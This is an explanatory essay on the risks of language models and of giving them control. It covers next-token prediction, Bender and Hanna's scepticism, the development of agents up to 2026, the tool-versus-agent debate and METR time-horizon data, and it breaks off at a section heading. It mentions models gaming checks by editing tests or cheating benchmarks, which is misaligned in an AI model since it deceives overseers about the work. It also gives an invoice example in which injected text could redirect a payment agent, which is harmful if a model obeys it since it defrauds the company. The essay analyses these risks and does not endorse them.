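# Whether to Be Cautious About Text Generators: Risks from Their Later Development and from Handing Them Control

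## The argument for caution and what a text generator is

A language model is a computer program that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce their answers by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text. Some researchers conclude that these programs only synthesize text, without understanding it, and that talk of them causing a catastrophe is fantasy. The best known are Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute.

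The usual answer to Bender and Hanna is that they have described the machines wrongly, and much of the dispute has been about whether language models reason or know what words mean. Another answer accepts their description for the sake of argument. Even if a language model only produces text, developers may build it into something more, and people may give its output power over things that matter. Either would be a reason for caution, whether or not the model understands language.

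### Predicting the next word

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, explain prediction with the unfinished phrase "So long and thanks for". A language model takes those five words and returns a probability for each word that could come next:

| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| all | 0.44 |
| the | 0.33 |
| your | 0.15 |
| that | 0.08 |

The four numbers add up to 1 only because this toy example has no other options. A real model spreads its probability over a vocabulary of many thousands of "tokens", which are words or parts of words.

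A program gets text from such a list by sampling from it repeatedly, as lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) explain. It draws one word at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so that "all" comes up a little under half the time and "that" about one time in twelve. It adds the word to the end of the phrase, feeds the longer phrase back into the model and draws again. Wolfram (2023), in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, shows that always taking the top word soon makes the text flat and repetitive, so the software chooses lower-ranked words some of the time.

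Developers can't get the probabilities simply by counting phrases. Wolfram calculates that the roughly 40,000 common words in English make 1.6 billion possible pairs and 60 trillion possible triples, while a crawl of the web might yield a few hundred billion words in all. Nobody has ever written most of the twenty-word sequences a model might have to continue. So developers estimate the probabilities with a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Bender agrees with her opponents about the mechanics. Her lecture slides, *ChatGP-why* (2023), give the standard training procedure, which is to compare the network's prediction with the word that actually came next and, where they differ, adjust the numbers slightly.

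A model with only this training is called a base model, and it behaves more oddly than a chatbot. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, the journalist Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an early base model small enough to run on her laptop. GPT-2 continued her sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire", followed by more invented history, instead of answering. In the text it learned from, answers don't usually follow questions. Chatbots answer because their developers trained them further, first to follow instructions and then to produce replies that people approve of.

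A base model cannot affect anything by itself. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, describes it as a function from a sequence of tokens to a list of probabilities, which does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system. Even drawing the next word from those probabilities requires other software. The resulting text can then affect the world either through software that executes it as a command or through a person who reads it and acts on it.

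People can open those routes to different degrees. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank systems from least to most autonomous. At the lowest level, a program prints the model's text on a screen and a human stays in control. At the highest, the model writes new code, the program runs it, and the system has control. They argue that the risk to people rises as users give up more control.

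### Bender and Hanna's position

Margaret Mitchell, the lead author of that scale, also helped write *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper coined the phrase "stochastic parrot", which sceptics adopted as a slogan. "Stochastic" means random, and the phrase describes a system that stitches together bits of language from its training data without reference to what they mean.

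The case for the "without meaning" part rests on a thought experiment that Bender published with Alexander Koller in 2020 and retells in her slides. Two people exchange messages while an octopus listens in. Once it has learned which replies tend to follow which messages, it starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk about sunsets well. But then the other person, facing a bear with only a stick, asks what to do, and the octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick. Bender used GPT-2 output as its reply: "The bear is chasing me!" For Bender, meaning is a relation between language and something outside language, so a system exposed only to language cannot learn it.

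Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) point out in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that "predicts the next word" and "parrot" are separate claims. A next-word predictor could in principle be sensitive to meaning, and real parrots mimic sounds without predicting anything. Bender and Hanna make both claims in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on that over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a 2024 opinion essay in Scientific American. They write that "text-synthesis machines" extrude fluent text without understanding it or being able to reason, and compare them to enormous Magic 8 Balls because people frame a prompt as a question and then treat the output as an answer. Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, repeats that the models behind current chatbots are "only manipulating linguistic form".

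The essay also criticizes a 2023 statement on "the risk of extinction from AI" that hundreds of industry leaders signed. Bender and Hanna think such warnings distract regulators from harms that are already happening: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft by management software, and a spreading "spill" of synthetic text that makes reliable sources harder to find. They also think the warnings flatter the companies by implying that their products are powerful enough to end the world. Bender called this rhetoric "a large distraction and a sales technique" in Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (2023). She had not softened her view when Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quoted her on the companies' "unsubstantiated claims of power".

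She may be right about the motives, but that wouldn't settle whether the danger is real, because a company can exaggerate a real danger for profit.

At the end of the essay, Bender and Hanna ask policymakers to study "the harms caused by delegating authority to automated systems", including the disempowerment of the poor and heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families. Bender's 2026 article devotes a section to this idea. The section opens with Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and later turned against such projects. He wrote in 1976 that computers can produce judicial decisions or psychiatric judgments in the sense that they can flip coins, but that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom."

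Bender's most recent example is from Albania, where the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced in September 2025 that a government chatbot named Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public tenders, to prevent corruption. Bender argues that a machine can award tenders if doing so is a mechanical procedure. She thinks it far more likely that the task takes judgment, in which case elected officials are shirking a duty and replacing their judgment with something like a lottery, probably a biased one.

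Bender already accepts half of the argument for caution. She holds that people hand decisions to text generators and that this does harm because the machine has no judgment. She and Hanna disagree with people who fear catastrophe on how bad the results of delegation could get, and on whether a text generator could ever do damage by doing something nobody had delegated to it.

### The premises

The full argument runs like this:

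1. A language model only produces text.
2. Developers can make that text do more, through further training or added software, and they have reasons to want to. (Call this later development.)
3. People can give the text effect, either by giving the system permission to act or by routinely doing what it says. (Call this handing over control.)
4. Once the text has effect, the harm it can do depends on what it controls and on how the system fails. It does not depend on whether the system understands anything.
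5. So the fact that a language model only produces text is no reason to rule out serious harm, and people should be careful about what they build from it and what they let it control.

Premise 1 is the sceptics' own description, and it can remain true when engineers turn a language model into an agent. They run the model in a loop that carries out its text as actions and feeds back the results, but each step inside the loop is still next-word prediction. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that added software changes the system without changing the predictor, and gives a modest example. GeneGPT, a language model with access to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

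The argument for caution does not require settling whether chatbots are just next-word predictors, because premises 2 to 4 are compatible with each of the main views. Piper thinks the label is false of today's chatbots because of all the training they receive after learning to predict text. One of her readers replied in The Argument that this training only shifts the probabilities, and that every language model is a next-word predictor at every stage. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that the phrase confuses levels of description and would fit human brains about as well. Grzankowski and colleagues remark that if everyone came to believe AI systems were just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see how such systems could pose an existential threat. They respond by arguing against that belief, whereas a defender of the argument for caution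 disputes that the belief should reassure anyone.

Premise 3 covers more than formal permission. A manager who always approves what the chatbot recommends has handed over control just as much as one who gives it the password. How people use the output can also matter more than the output itself. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 did only 2 percentage points better at diagnosis than doctors without it, a difference that was not statistically significant, while GPT-4 alone did 16 points better than the doctors without it. In a later trial that used the same cases but a different procedure, the doctor and the machine first made separate assessments, which the machine then combined. Accuracy rose to between 82 and 85 percent, compared with 75 percent with conventional resources. These trials measured benefits, but harm can vary with the procedure in the same way.

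As for premise 4, if someone wired the toy model from the textbook to the sluice gate of a dam, so that the gate opened whenever the next word was "that", it would open about one time in twelve. The people downstream would be in the same danger whether or not the model understood the phrase.

A sceptic could fairly object that the dam example is too easy, because opening a gate takes no skill. Some of the disasters people fear from AI would take a great deal of skill. To gain control of the world, a system would have to plan, adapt and get past people trying to stop it. If a machine without understanding can't do those things, then understanding does matter for that kind of harm. Premise 4 holds only if a system can be very good at a task while understanding nothing in Bender's sense.

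Lin thinks that whether a model is competent at tasks is a separate question from whether it has agency, in the sense of having beliefs and intentions. Bender doubts much of the evidence for competence. When a model seems to reason in a test, she suggests, it may only be modelling which words follow which, and the testers supply the reasoning when they read the result. This is a fair warning about tests but a weaker guide to what models will be unable to do, and such forecasts have been wrong before. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* notes that Bender and Koller's 2020 paper claimed that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Language models now do so routinely, so the task did not require whatever they lack, and nobody has a reliable list of the tasks that do.

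### Three sizes of harm

"No significant risk" can mean quite different things depending on the size of harm in question.

Ordinary harm falls on particular people or groups, and courts, regulators or employers can in principle put it right, though they often don't. It can still be severe, since a wrongful arrest can ruin a life. Most of the harms Bender and Hanna list are ordinary harms, as are those in two legal cases that Lin cites. In one, a tribunal held Air Canada liable for false information from its chatbot. In the other, lawyers had cited court decisions that an AI system made up.

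Catastrophic harm is harm that kills thousands or millions of people, or causes the collapse of something a whole country relies on, but from which humanity recovers.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's future. Human estimates of it vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that when researchers asked 241 language models a survey question about it, the median answer was 10.0 percent, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. This agreement is weak evidence because, as the researchers warn, the models' answers probably echo the published polls in their training data.

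Bender and Hanna acknowledge ordinary harm and accuse everyone else of neglecting it. They dismiss existential harm as "the fantasy of all-powerful machines possibly going rogue and destroying humanity." They say very little about harms between these extremes, where premises 3 and 4 matter most. A text generator with authority over a power grid or a hospital system could kill many people without going rogue or being all-powerful, if it made an error at a bad moment and nobody was checking. Even a reader who accepts everything the essay says about extinction would still need an answer to this risk.

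*The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) concluded that the language models of its day could do significant harm but raised no immediate catastrophic or existential concern. Even plentiful evidence of ordinary harm does not by itself show that catastrophic or existential harm is coming.

### Whether the argument proves too much

The best logical objection is that premises 2 and 3 are true of almost anything. Someone could wire a pocket calculator to a missile or run a ministry by horoscope, but nobody concludes that calculators and horoscopes call for special caution about catastrophe. If it were enough that developers and people can do such things, the argument would justify the same caution about every harmless tool.

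This is correct, and it limits what the premises can establish alone. For any given size of harm, the probability is roughly a product:

P(harm) = P(people give the output control over something that matters) × P(it fails badly, given that control) × P(nobody stops it in time, given the failure)

The word "can" implies only that no factor is zero. With made-up values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the product is 1 in 200. Raising the last factor to 0.5 makes it 1 in 40. Someone confident that humans will stay in control might instead set that factor at one in a million, which makes the risk almost zero. A 1-in-200 chance would be an emergency if the harm were extinction but negligible if it were an embarrassing email, so the size of the harm determines how much probability is worth worrying about. The probability has to be estimated separately, because a defender of caution who relies on the size of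 the harm alone can justify any precaution.

So the argument needs evidence that these steps are likely, and there are some grounds for thinking a text generator differs from a calculator. Grzankowski and colleagues compare two household products. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and have hardly changed it since. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but after children played with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds and sold it as a toy. They were asking what to call such things, but the contrast also matters for risk, because a tool is more worrying when its makers are adapting it than when someone merely could. Language models look more like Play-Doh. Mitchell and colleagues write that the marketing of AI agents as the industry's next big advance began in late 2024, and in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, a writer who had worked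 within the parrot tradition has moved away from using the parrot image to describe agents.

Text is also unusually easy to put into effect, because people already do so many important things through text, such as computer commands, purchase orders, legal filings and military orders. A calculator's output would need a good deal of extra engineering before it could do something like cancel a contract.

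People are also inclined to trust text generators, and Bender provides the best evidence for this. When Weizenbaum let people try ELIZA, which did little more than turn their statements back into questions, his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, and professional psychologists were soon discussing it as a way to widen access to therapy. Weizenbaum had expected that anyone who saw the rules would see through the program. Bender explains that people make sense of language by imagining a mind behind it, and do so by reflex even when no mind is there. If she is right, people are more likely to hand over control to a system that produces fluent text than to one that produces columns of figures, so the sceptics' own account of the machine gives us more reason to expect premise 3 to come true.

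A trusting secretary and an Albanian chatbot show that people give text generators authority they have not earned, but not that anyone will give them authority over something whose failure would kill thousands, or that the failure would go uncaught. That evidence can come only from actual cases of what developers have built out of text predictors, what people then let the systems control, what went wrong, and who noticed in time. Only some of these cases provide it.

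## How text predictors were developed into agents, 2020 to 2026

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a base model. Customers sent it a passage of text and got back a continuation. By late 2026 software companies were leaving language models to work on their code overnight. Developers made this possible by adding training on instructions and human ratings, access to other software, a loop that runs the commands the model writes, training on tasks with checkable answers, and finally teams of agents. The models still predicted the next token, but these additions changed which tokens they were likely to produce and what happened afterward.

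### From continuing text to answering requests

GPT-3's network had 175 billion adjustable numbers, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2's, but like GPT-2, it often continued a question instead of answering it. To get a translation, people had to write text whose most likely continuation was the translation. They typed a few English sentences with their French versions, then one more English sentence, and let GPT-3 continue the text.

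OpenAI fixed much of this with a further round of training and released the result, InstructGPT, in January 2022. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors also ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second network to predict those rankings. In the last step, called reinforcement learning, the model generated answers, the second network scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a version with only 1.3 billion adjustable numbers to those from the original GPT-3. For ChatGPT, released in November 2022, OpenAI used much the same method on a later model. Developers call all training after the initial training in prediction "post-training".

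Training on human ratings already changed what a model's probabilities meant. GPT-3's probability for a word was an estimate of how often that word would come next in human-written text. InstructGPT's probability also depended on how well the finished answer would please a rater. But the answer still only appeared on a screen and had no further effect unless a person acted on it.

### Where text becomes action

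Developers wrote programs that found commands in a model's text and carried them out, without a person having to read the text first. Within weeks of GPT-3's release, somebody had connected it to a computer's command line. In December 2021 OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could research a question online by generating commands to search, follow a link or quote a passage.

Suppose a company uses a system of this kind to pay its bills.

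1. An employee types "Pay the October invoice from Harlow Printing." The program puts this request below a list of the commands it will accept and sends the whole text to the model.
2. The model generates `find_invoice("Harlow Printing", "October")`. The program recognises the format, searches the company's files and adds what it finds to the end of the text: an invoice for £1,840, with an account number.
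3. The program sends the longer text back to the model, which generates `find_supplier("Harlow Printing")`. The program adds the account number that the company has on record, which is the same as the one on the invoice.
4. The model generates `send_payment("Harlow Printing", 1840)`. The program passes the order to the bank, the bank moves the money, and the program adds "payment accepted" to the text.
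5. The model generates "The invoice has been paid." This contains no command, so the program shows it to the employee and stops.

Throughout, the model only generates text. The money moves because the program passes the order to the bank in step 4. Someone could prevent the payment by deleting the order before then, but deleting it afterward would not bring the money back. A few lines of ordinary code turn the text into a payment, and the developer could just as easily have written code that shows the order to the employee and waits for a yes.

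The searches in steps 2 and 3 are also actions, although they don't move any money. They matter because their results become part of the text that the model continues. If the invoice included the sentence "Our bank details have changed, so please update your records before paying", the model would receive that sentence along with the employee's request. It might well continue with a command to change the account number, even though nobody at the company had asked for that.

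A language model inside a loop like this is an agent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page where the nonprofit METR publishes its tests of AI systems, uses the word "scaffold" for the software that runs the loop and gives the model its tools.

Scaffolds are easy to write, but for some time they were not much use. In spring 2023 a free program called AutoGPT let anyone run GPT-4 in a loop towards a goal they chose. It drew enormous interest but often got stuck repeating itself. Long tasks were hard because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time and one mistake ruins the job, it will finish a 20-step job only 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will finish 82 percent of the time. This calculation is too pessimistic for real agents, which can notice a mistake and try again, but a small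 gain in reliability at each step can still make much longer jobs possible.

### Training for success

Developers got much of that reliability by training models on the tasks themselves. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in September 2024, to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In May 2025 it released Codex, a coding agent trained on programming tasks to keep running tests until they passed.

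In a common version of this training, the model gets a task whose result a computer can check, such as repairing a faulty program so that it passes a set of tests. Say the model makes eight attempts and two pass. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.25. The software subtracts that average from each score, which leaves 0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure. It then adjusts the network to make the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and the tokens in the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to those numbers.

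The training now has a different target:

- Training in prediction maximises the probability of the token that a human writer actually put next.
- Reinforcement learning on tasks maximises the average score of text that the model generates itself.

In the second case, the score does not involve any comparison with human writing. Training makes an attempt more likely if it passes the tests, even if no person would have written it that way, and less likely if it fails, even if it reads like the work of a good programmer.

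AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind built in the 2010s, went through the same change of target. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since revised) recounts how the program first learned to predict the next move in records of human games, then trained by playing against itself to win. It was about as good as a professional after learning to predict moves and became better than any human through self-play, partly because it could explore positions that never came up in the human games.

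The rules of Go settle who won, so results can be checked perfectly. Among the tasks language models do, programming and mathematics come closest to this, and models have improved most at them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up mainly on measures of those two fields. It found no speed-up on another test, in which models could not use outside software, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Even in programming, progress sped up less than some people had expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that a great deal more reinforcement learning would make progress very fast in 2025. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress by August had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

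### The reply that it is still generated text

One of Kelsey Piper's sceptical readers replied that the model is still a text generator. This correctly describes the mechanism, and reinforcement learning doesn't show that the model understands anything in Emily Bender's sense.

Once developers train a model on results, saying that it "only predicts text" no longer implies that it can't be much better at a task than the people whose writing it learned from. That limit seemed to follow when the phrase meant that the model's text would resemble what people write. After training on results, the model's probabilities are more like habits that were reinforced because they led to success, and they are no longer estimates of what a human writer would put next. The word "predicts" has therefore lost most of its meaning too.

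The reply also does not change the fact that the £1,840 was paid. The order to the bank in step 4 was generated text, and the bank acted on it.

Training on results also bears on the objection that the worst disasters would take skill. Reinforcement learning rewards skill directly, regardless of understanding, so if a program without understanding can pass the tests, training will make it better at passing them. The sceptic's remaining defence is that someone has to be able to write the tests. Gaining power over people who are trying to prevent it has no answer sheet, so the strength of the objection depends largely on how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

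Checkers can also be wrong. If the model can pass the tests by editing them, training reinforces that behavior too. METR's reviewers therefore check suspicious successes by hand for "reward hacks", in which an agent exploits the scoring instead of doing the task.

### Agents that direct other agents

In 2026 AI companies were selling models that could start further agents by generating another kind of command. In the invoice example, the model might generate `start_agent("Find out whether Harlow Printing has changed banks")`. The program would start a second loop with its own text, let it run, and add the second agent's final answer to the first agent's text. The first model writes the second model's instructions, and the employee may never read them.

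On the day Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, Arcade, a company that sells software for agents, described the model with an example in which a main agent, the "orchestrator", might have one sub-agent search for documentation while another checks the code. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that Fable 5's lead over its other models grew with the length and complexity of the task. Both companies had products to sell, but one would expect such a lead if developers had been training models for long tasks.

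Some companies are also building agents that start work without being asked. Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, set out to build agents that could run for hours at a time, but says the models weren't good enough in its first year. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional interview, Cognition's Silas Alberti says that Devin can now watch a team's chat channel and start on a problem unprompted. He expects the agent to start nine in ten sessions within a year or two. He has a commercial interest in that forecast, though the feature already exists.

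### Karnofsky's case for tools

Long before GPT-3, people had argued about whether advanced AI would have to act at all. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections, reproduced in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

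His example was Google Maps, which is far better than he is at planning a route. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and if he doesn't like it, he changes the settings or ignores it. Nothing in the program gives it a reason to trick him into taking a particular road.

*Tools versus agents*, another forum post, sets out his definitions. A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then shows the result to a person, along with the alternatives and their likely effects, while an agent carries out the action. In the post's example, an AI asked to prevent human suffering produces two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. A person who saw both could easily choose between them, but an agent would carry out whichever scored higher, which might be the plan to kill everybody.

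Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculation from execution in nearly all modern software, and so could always stop after the calculation. He therefore thought that an AI as capable as a human in all areas could be extremely useful while only giving advice, and that this "ought to be our default picture" of how such a system would work.

### Branwen's answer

Branwen doubts that people will be content with advice. Hardly anyone wants directions for their own sake; they want to arrive. And a person who has to approve every step slows everything down. The limit is known as Amdahl's law. If people account for a share *h* of the time a job takes, and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster, then

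overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Branwen gives the example of a trading program in which a human overseer accounts for half of the delay. Even an infinitely fast machine would only double the speed of the whole process. A rival firm without an overseer doesn't face this limit, so the gain from removing the overseer grows as the machine improves.

The person may also stop improving the result. In the late 1990s, strong players who teamed up with a chess computer chose most of the moves themselves and used the machine to check for blunders. The machine gradually took over most of the play. Branwen writes that from about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

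Branwen's other main argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as more useful. An agent can look for the data it most needs, try things out, and spend longer on the hard parts of a problem, while a tool gives its best guess from the data it was given. Branwen concedes that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

Branwen also uses Karnofsky's example of Google Maps to argue against him. So many drivers follow its directions that it changes the traffic and can make it worse for everyone. The program doesn't drive the cars, but people have handed it control by routinely following its directions.

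### What developers did

Karnofsky was right that calculation and execution can be separated. The invoice program shows where one ends and the other begins, and many coding agents have a setting that makes them ask a person before each command. But he was wrong to expect that separation to be the default. Developers began connecting GPT-3 to other software almost as soon as they had access to it, and the leading companies have since trained their models specifically to act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same explanation as Branwen, that this makes business sense and users want it. Yudkowsky is not a neutral source, since he founded the institute that Karnofsky was criticizing, but the companies' own advertising supports him on this point.

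The economic argument has limits. Spreadsheets are still tools after more than forty years, and no spreadsheet that acts on its own initiative has replaced them. People often use a spreadsheet to think something through, and removing the person would defeat that purpose. The pressure to remove the person is strongest where the human step is slow and adds little, as when a clerk copies figures from an invoice into a payment form. A lot of office work and programming is like that.

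The record on intelligence is more mixed. Branwen counts many things as actions, including attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. By that definition, GPT-3 was already partly an agent because it used attention, although it could not send an email. A definition that broad leaves out the distinction that mattered to Karnofsky, whether a person sees the plan before anything happens. AlphaGo is a much better example, and developers of language models have followed the same path, working on prediction for years and then adding reinforcement learning, though most of the models' knowledge still comes from prediction.

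Neither writer expected a single model to be both a tool and an agent. Branwen later added a note to the essay about how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. This makes sense, since much of what people write is about people making plans and carrying them out. The same model can explain an invoice in a chat window and pay it from inside a loop, and the only difference is the software around it. A company therefore cannot ensure that its model remains only a tool, because any customer with access to it can write the loop. Some researchers still want to build predictors that never act, but they would have to resist the incentives of both the companies and their customers.

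### The length of task agents can finish

METR has the best-known measurements of how far all this has gone. It gives agents a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do most of the same tasks against the clock. A task's length is the time it takes the people, however long the agent needs. METR runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

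P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, and *k* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. *H*, the agent's 50 percent time horizon, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The agents work in closed test environments, so these results measure their abilities but not what people have allowed them to do.

METR's estimates for OpenAI's models, with the November 2026 figure for comparison, run as follows:

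| Model | Year | What developers had added by then | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Prediction only | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | Instructions and human ratings | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Access to other software | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Best public models from any company | November 2026 | Longer tasks, teams of agents | Up to 27 hours |

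The additions don't account for all of the improvement, because each model's training also used more computing power than the previous model's. METR also changed its tasks over time, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

The last row comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). They added tasks much longer than the old ones and some that call for judgment, and found that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Growth used to be slower, with Greenblatt estimating in August 2025 that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

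*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Its time horizon under this condition was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The tasks were different from METR's, so the ratio between the two figures isn't meaningful, but agents' ability evidently depends heavily on the text they write for themselves as they work. Performance without written reasoning has improved as well. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected such horizons to reach 30 minutes only at the end of the decade.

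The exact number of hours is less reliable than the trend. Long tasks are expensive to create, and only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set METR introduced in January were eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). In February, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours. It then corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' results, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours for that figure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, but in March she called her forecasts much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, though it comes from the new tasks.

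Outsiders who reanalysed the data came to similar conclusions. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent however the analysis was done. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that a half-hour task is barely harder for AI systems than a two-minute one, but that difficulty climbs steadily for tasks longer than half an hour. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

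Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that later in 2026 the strongest models began to exceed the range of the tests or undermine them by cheating, which made clean comparisons harder.

An agent that controls a company's bank account would need to succeed far more than half the time. METR first estimated that Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take human experts 14 and a half hours with 50 percent reliability. At 80 percent reliability, the estimate was only 1 hour and 3 minutes, and a payment system that failed one time in five would still be unacceptable. METR doesn't publish an estimate for 99 percent reliability because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones. The best-known measure of agents' abilities therefore doesn't extend to the much higher reliability needed for handing over control.

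The tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions and a computer can score the result, which also makes such tasks suitable for reinforcement learning. The people METR pays to do them are as new to the work as a new hire, and would be faster on a project they knew. Branwen's economic argument and the companies' plans are about ordinary jobs, where the results look less impressive. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their models' work inside the companies. He calculates that, at 80 percent reliability, horizons estimated on METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's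 internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on another index, so the multiples are rough, but even a third of that gap would be large.

Results from METR's new judgment tasks support the same conclusion. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results are the best current evidence for the sceptics' view that training on checkable results has produced much less skill at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. But METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests a year earlier, and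 it now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on tasks like these will remain hard to establish.

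## Two assessments from 2024 that found little or no risk of takeover

Two assessments that sceptics could point to came out in the summer of 2024, shortly before OpenAI released o1. A team from the University of Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt tested a range of language models, and the University of Bath announced that such models pose no existential threat to humanity. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, listed the abilities an AI system might need to take over the world and found that language models fell well short. The team based its argument on how language models work, while Baum based his mostly on what they could do at the time.

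### What the Bath and Darmstadt team tested

The team was studying "emergent abilities". As developers made language models larger and trained them on more text, scores on some tests suddenly jumped, even though nobody had trained the models for those tests. This encouraged people who hoped size alone would bring intelligence, but it worried others, because a model that had unexpectedly become able to reason logically might next become able to make its own plans.

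Harish Tayyar Madabushi of Bath, Iryna Gurevych of Darmstadt and three colleagues suspected a more ordinary cause, in-context learning, which means doing a task from examples in the prompt. GPT-3 translated sentences this way. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) give another example in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*. When the prompt is "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a base model answers 12, because both finished sums are too large by one and the model continues the pattern.

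According to heise online's *Study: Large language models are still a long way from human thinking*, the team gave 22 tasks to 20 models from the GPT, T5, Falcon and LLaMA families. Base models could not do the more complex tasks unless the prompt included examples. Models trained to follow instructions could do many of them without examples. This had looked like a new ability, but these were largely the same tasks that base models could do with examples. The team inferred that an instruction sets off the same process as a set of examples. In-context learning, memory and fluency could account for everything the models did, so there was no need to suppose that they had begun to reason.

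The overlap is suggestive, but two different methods can also succeed on the same easy tasks and fail on the same hard ones. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) followed this up by doing the instruction training themselves, 90 times, and comparing the results with the base models. Scores before and after training were significantly correlated. They concluded that the text a model first learned from limits what it can do, with or without instruction training. Their largest model had 13 billion adjustable numbers, less than a tenth as many as GPT-3.

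Within those limits, this is good evidence for the sceptics. Teaching a base model to follow instructions was the first kind of later development, and it seems to have made existing abilities easier to use without adding many new ones.

### From the finding to the headline

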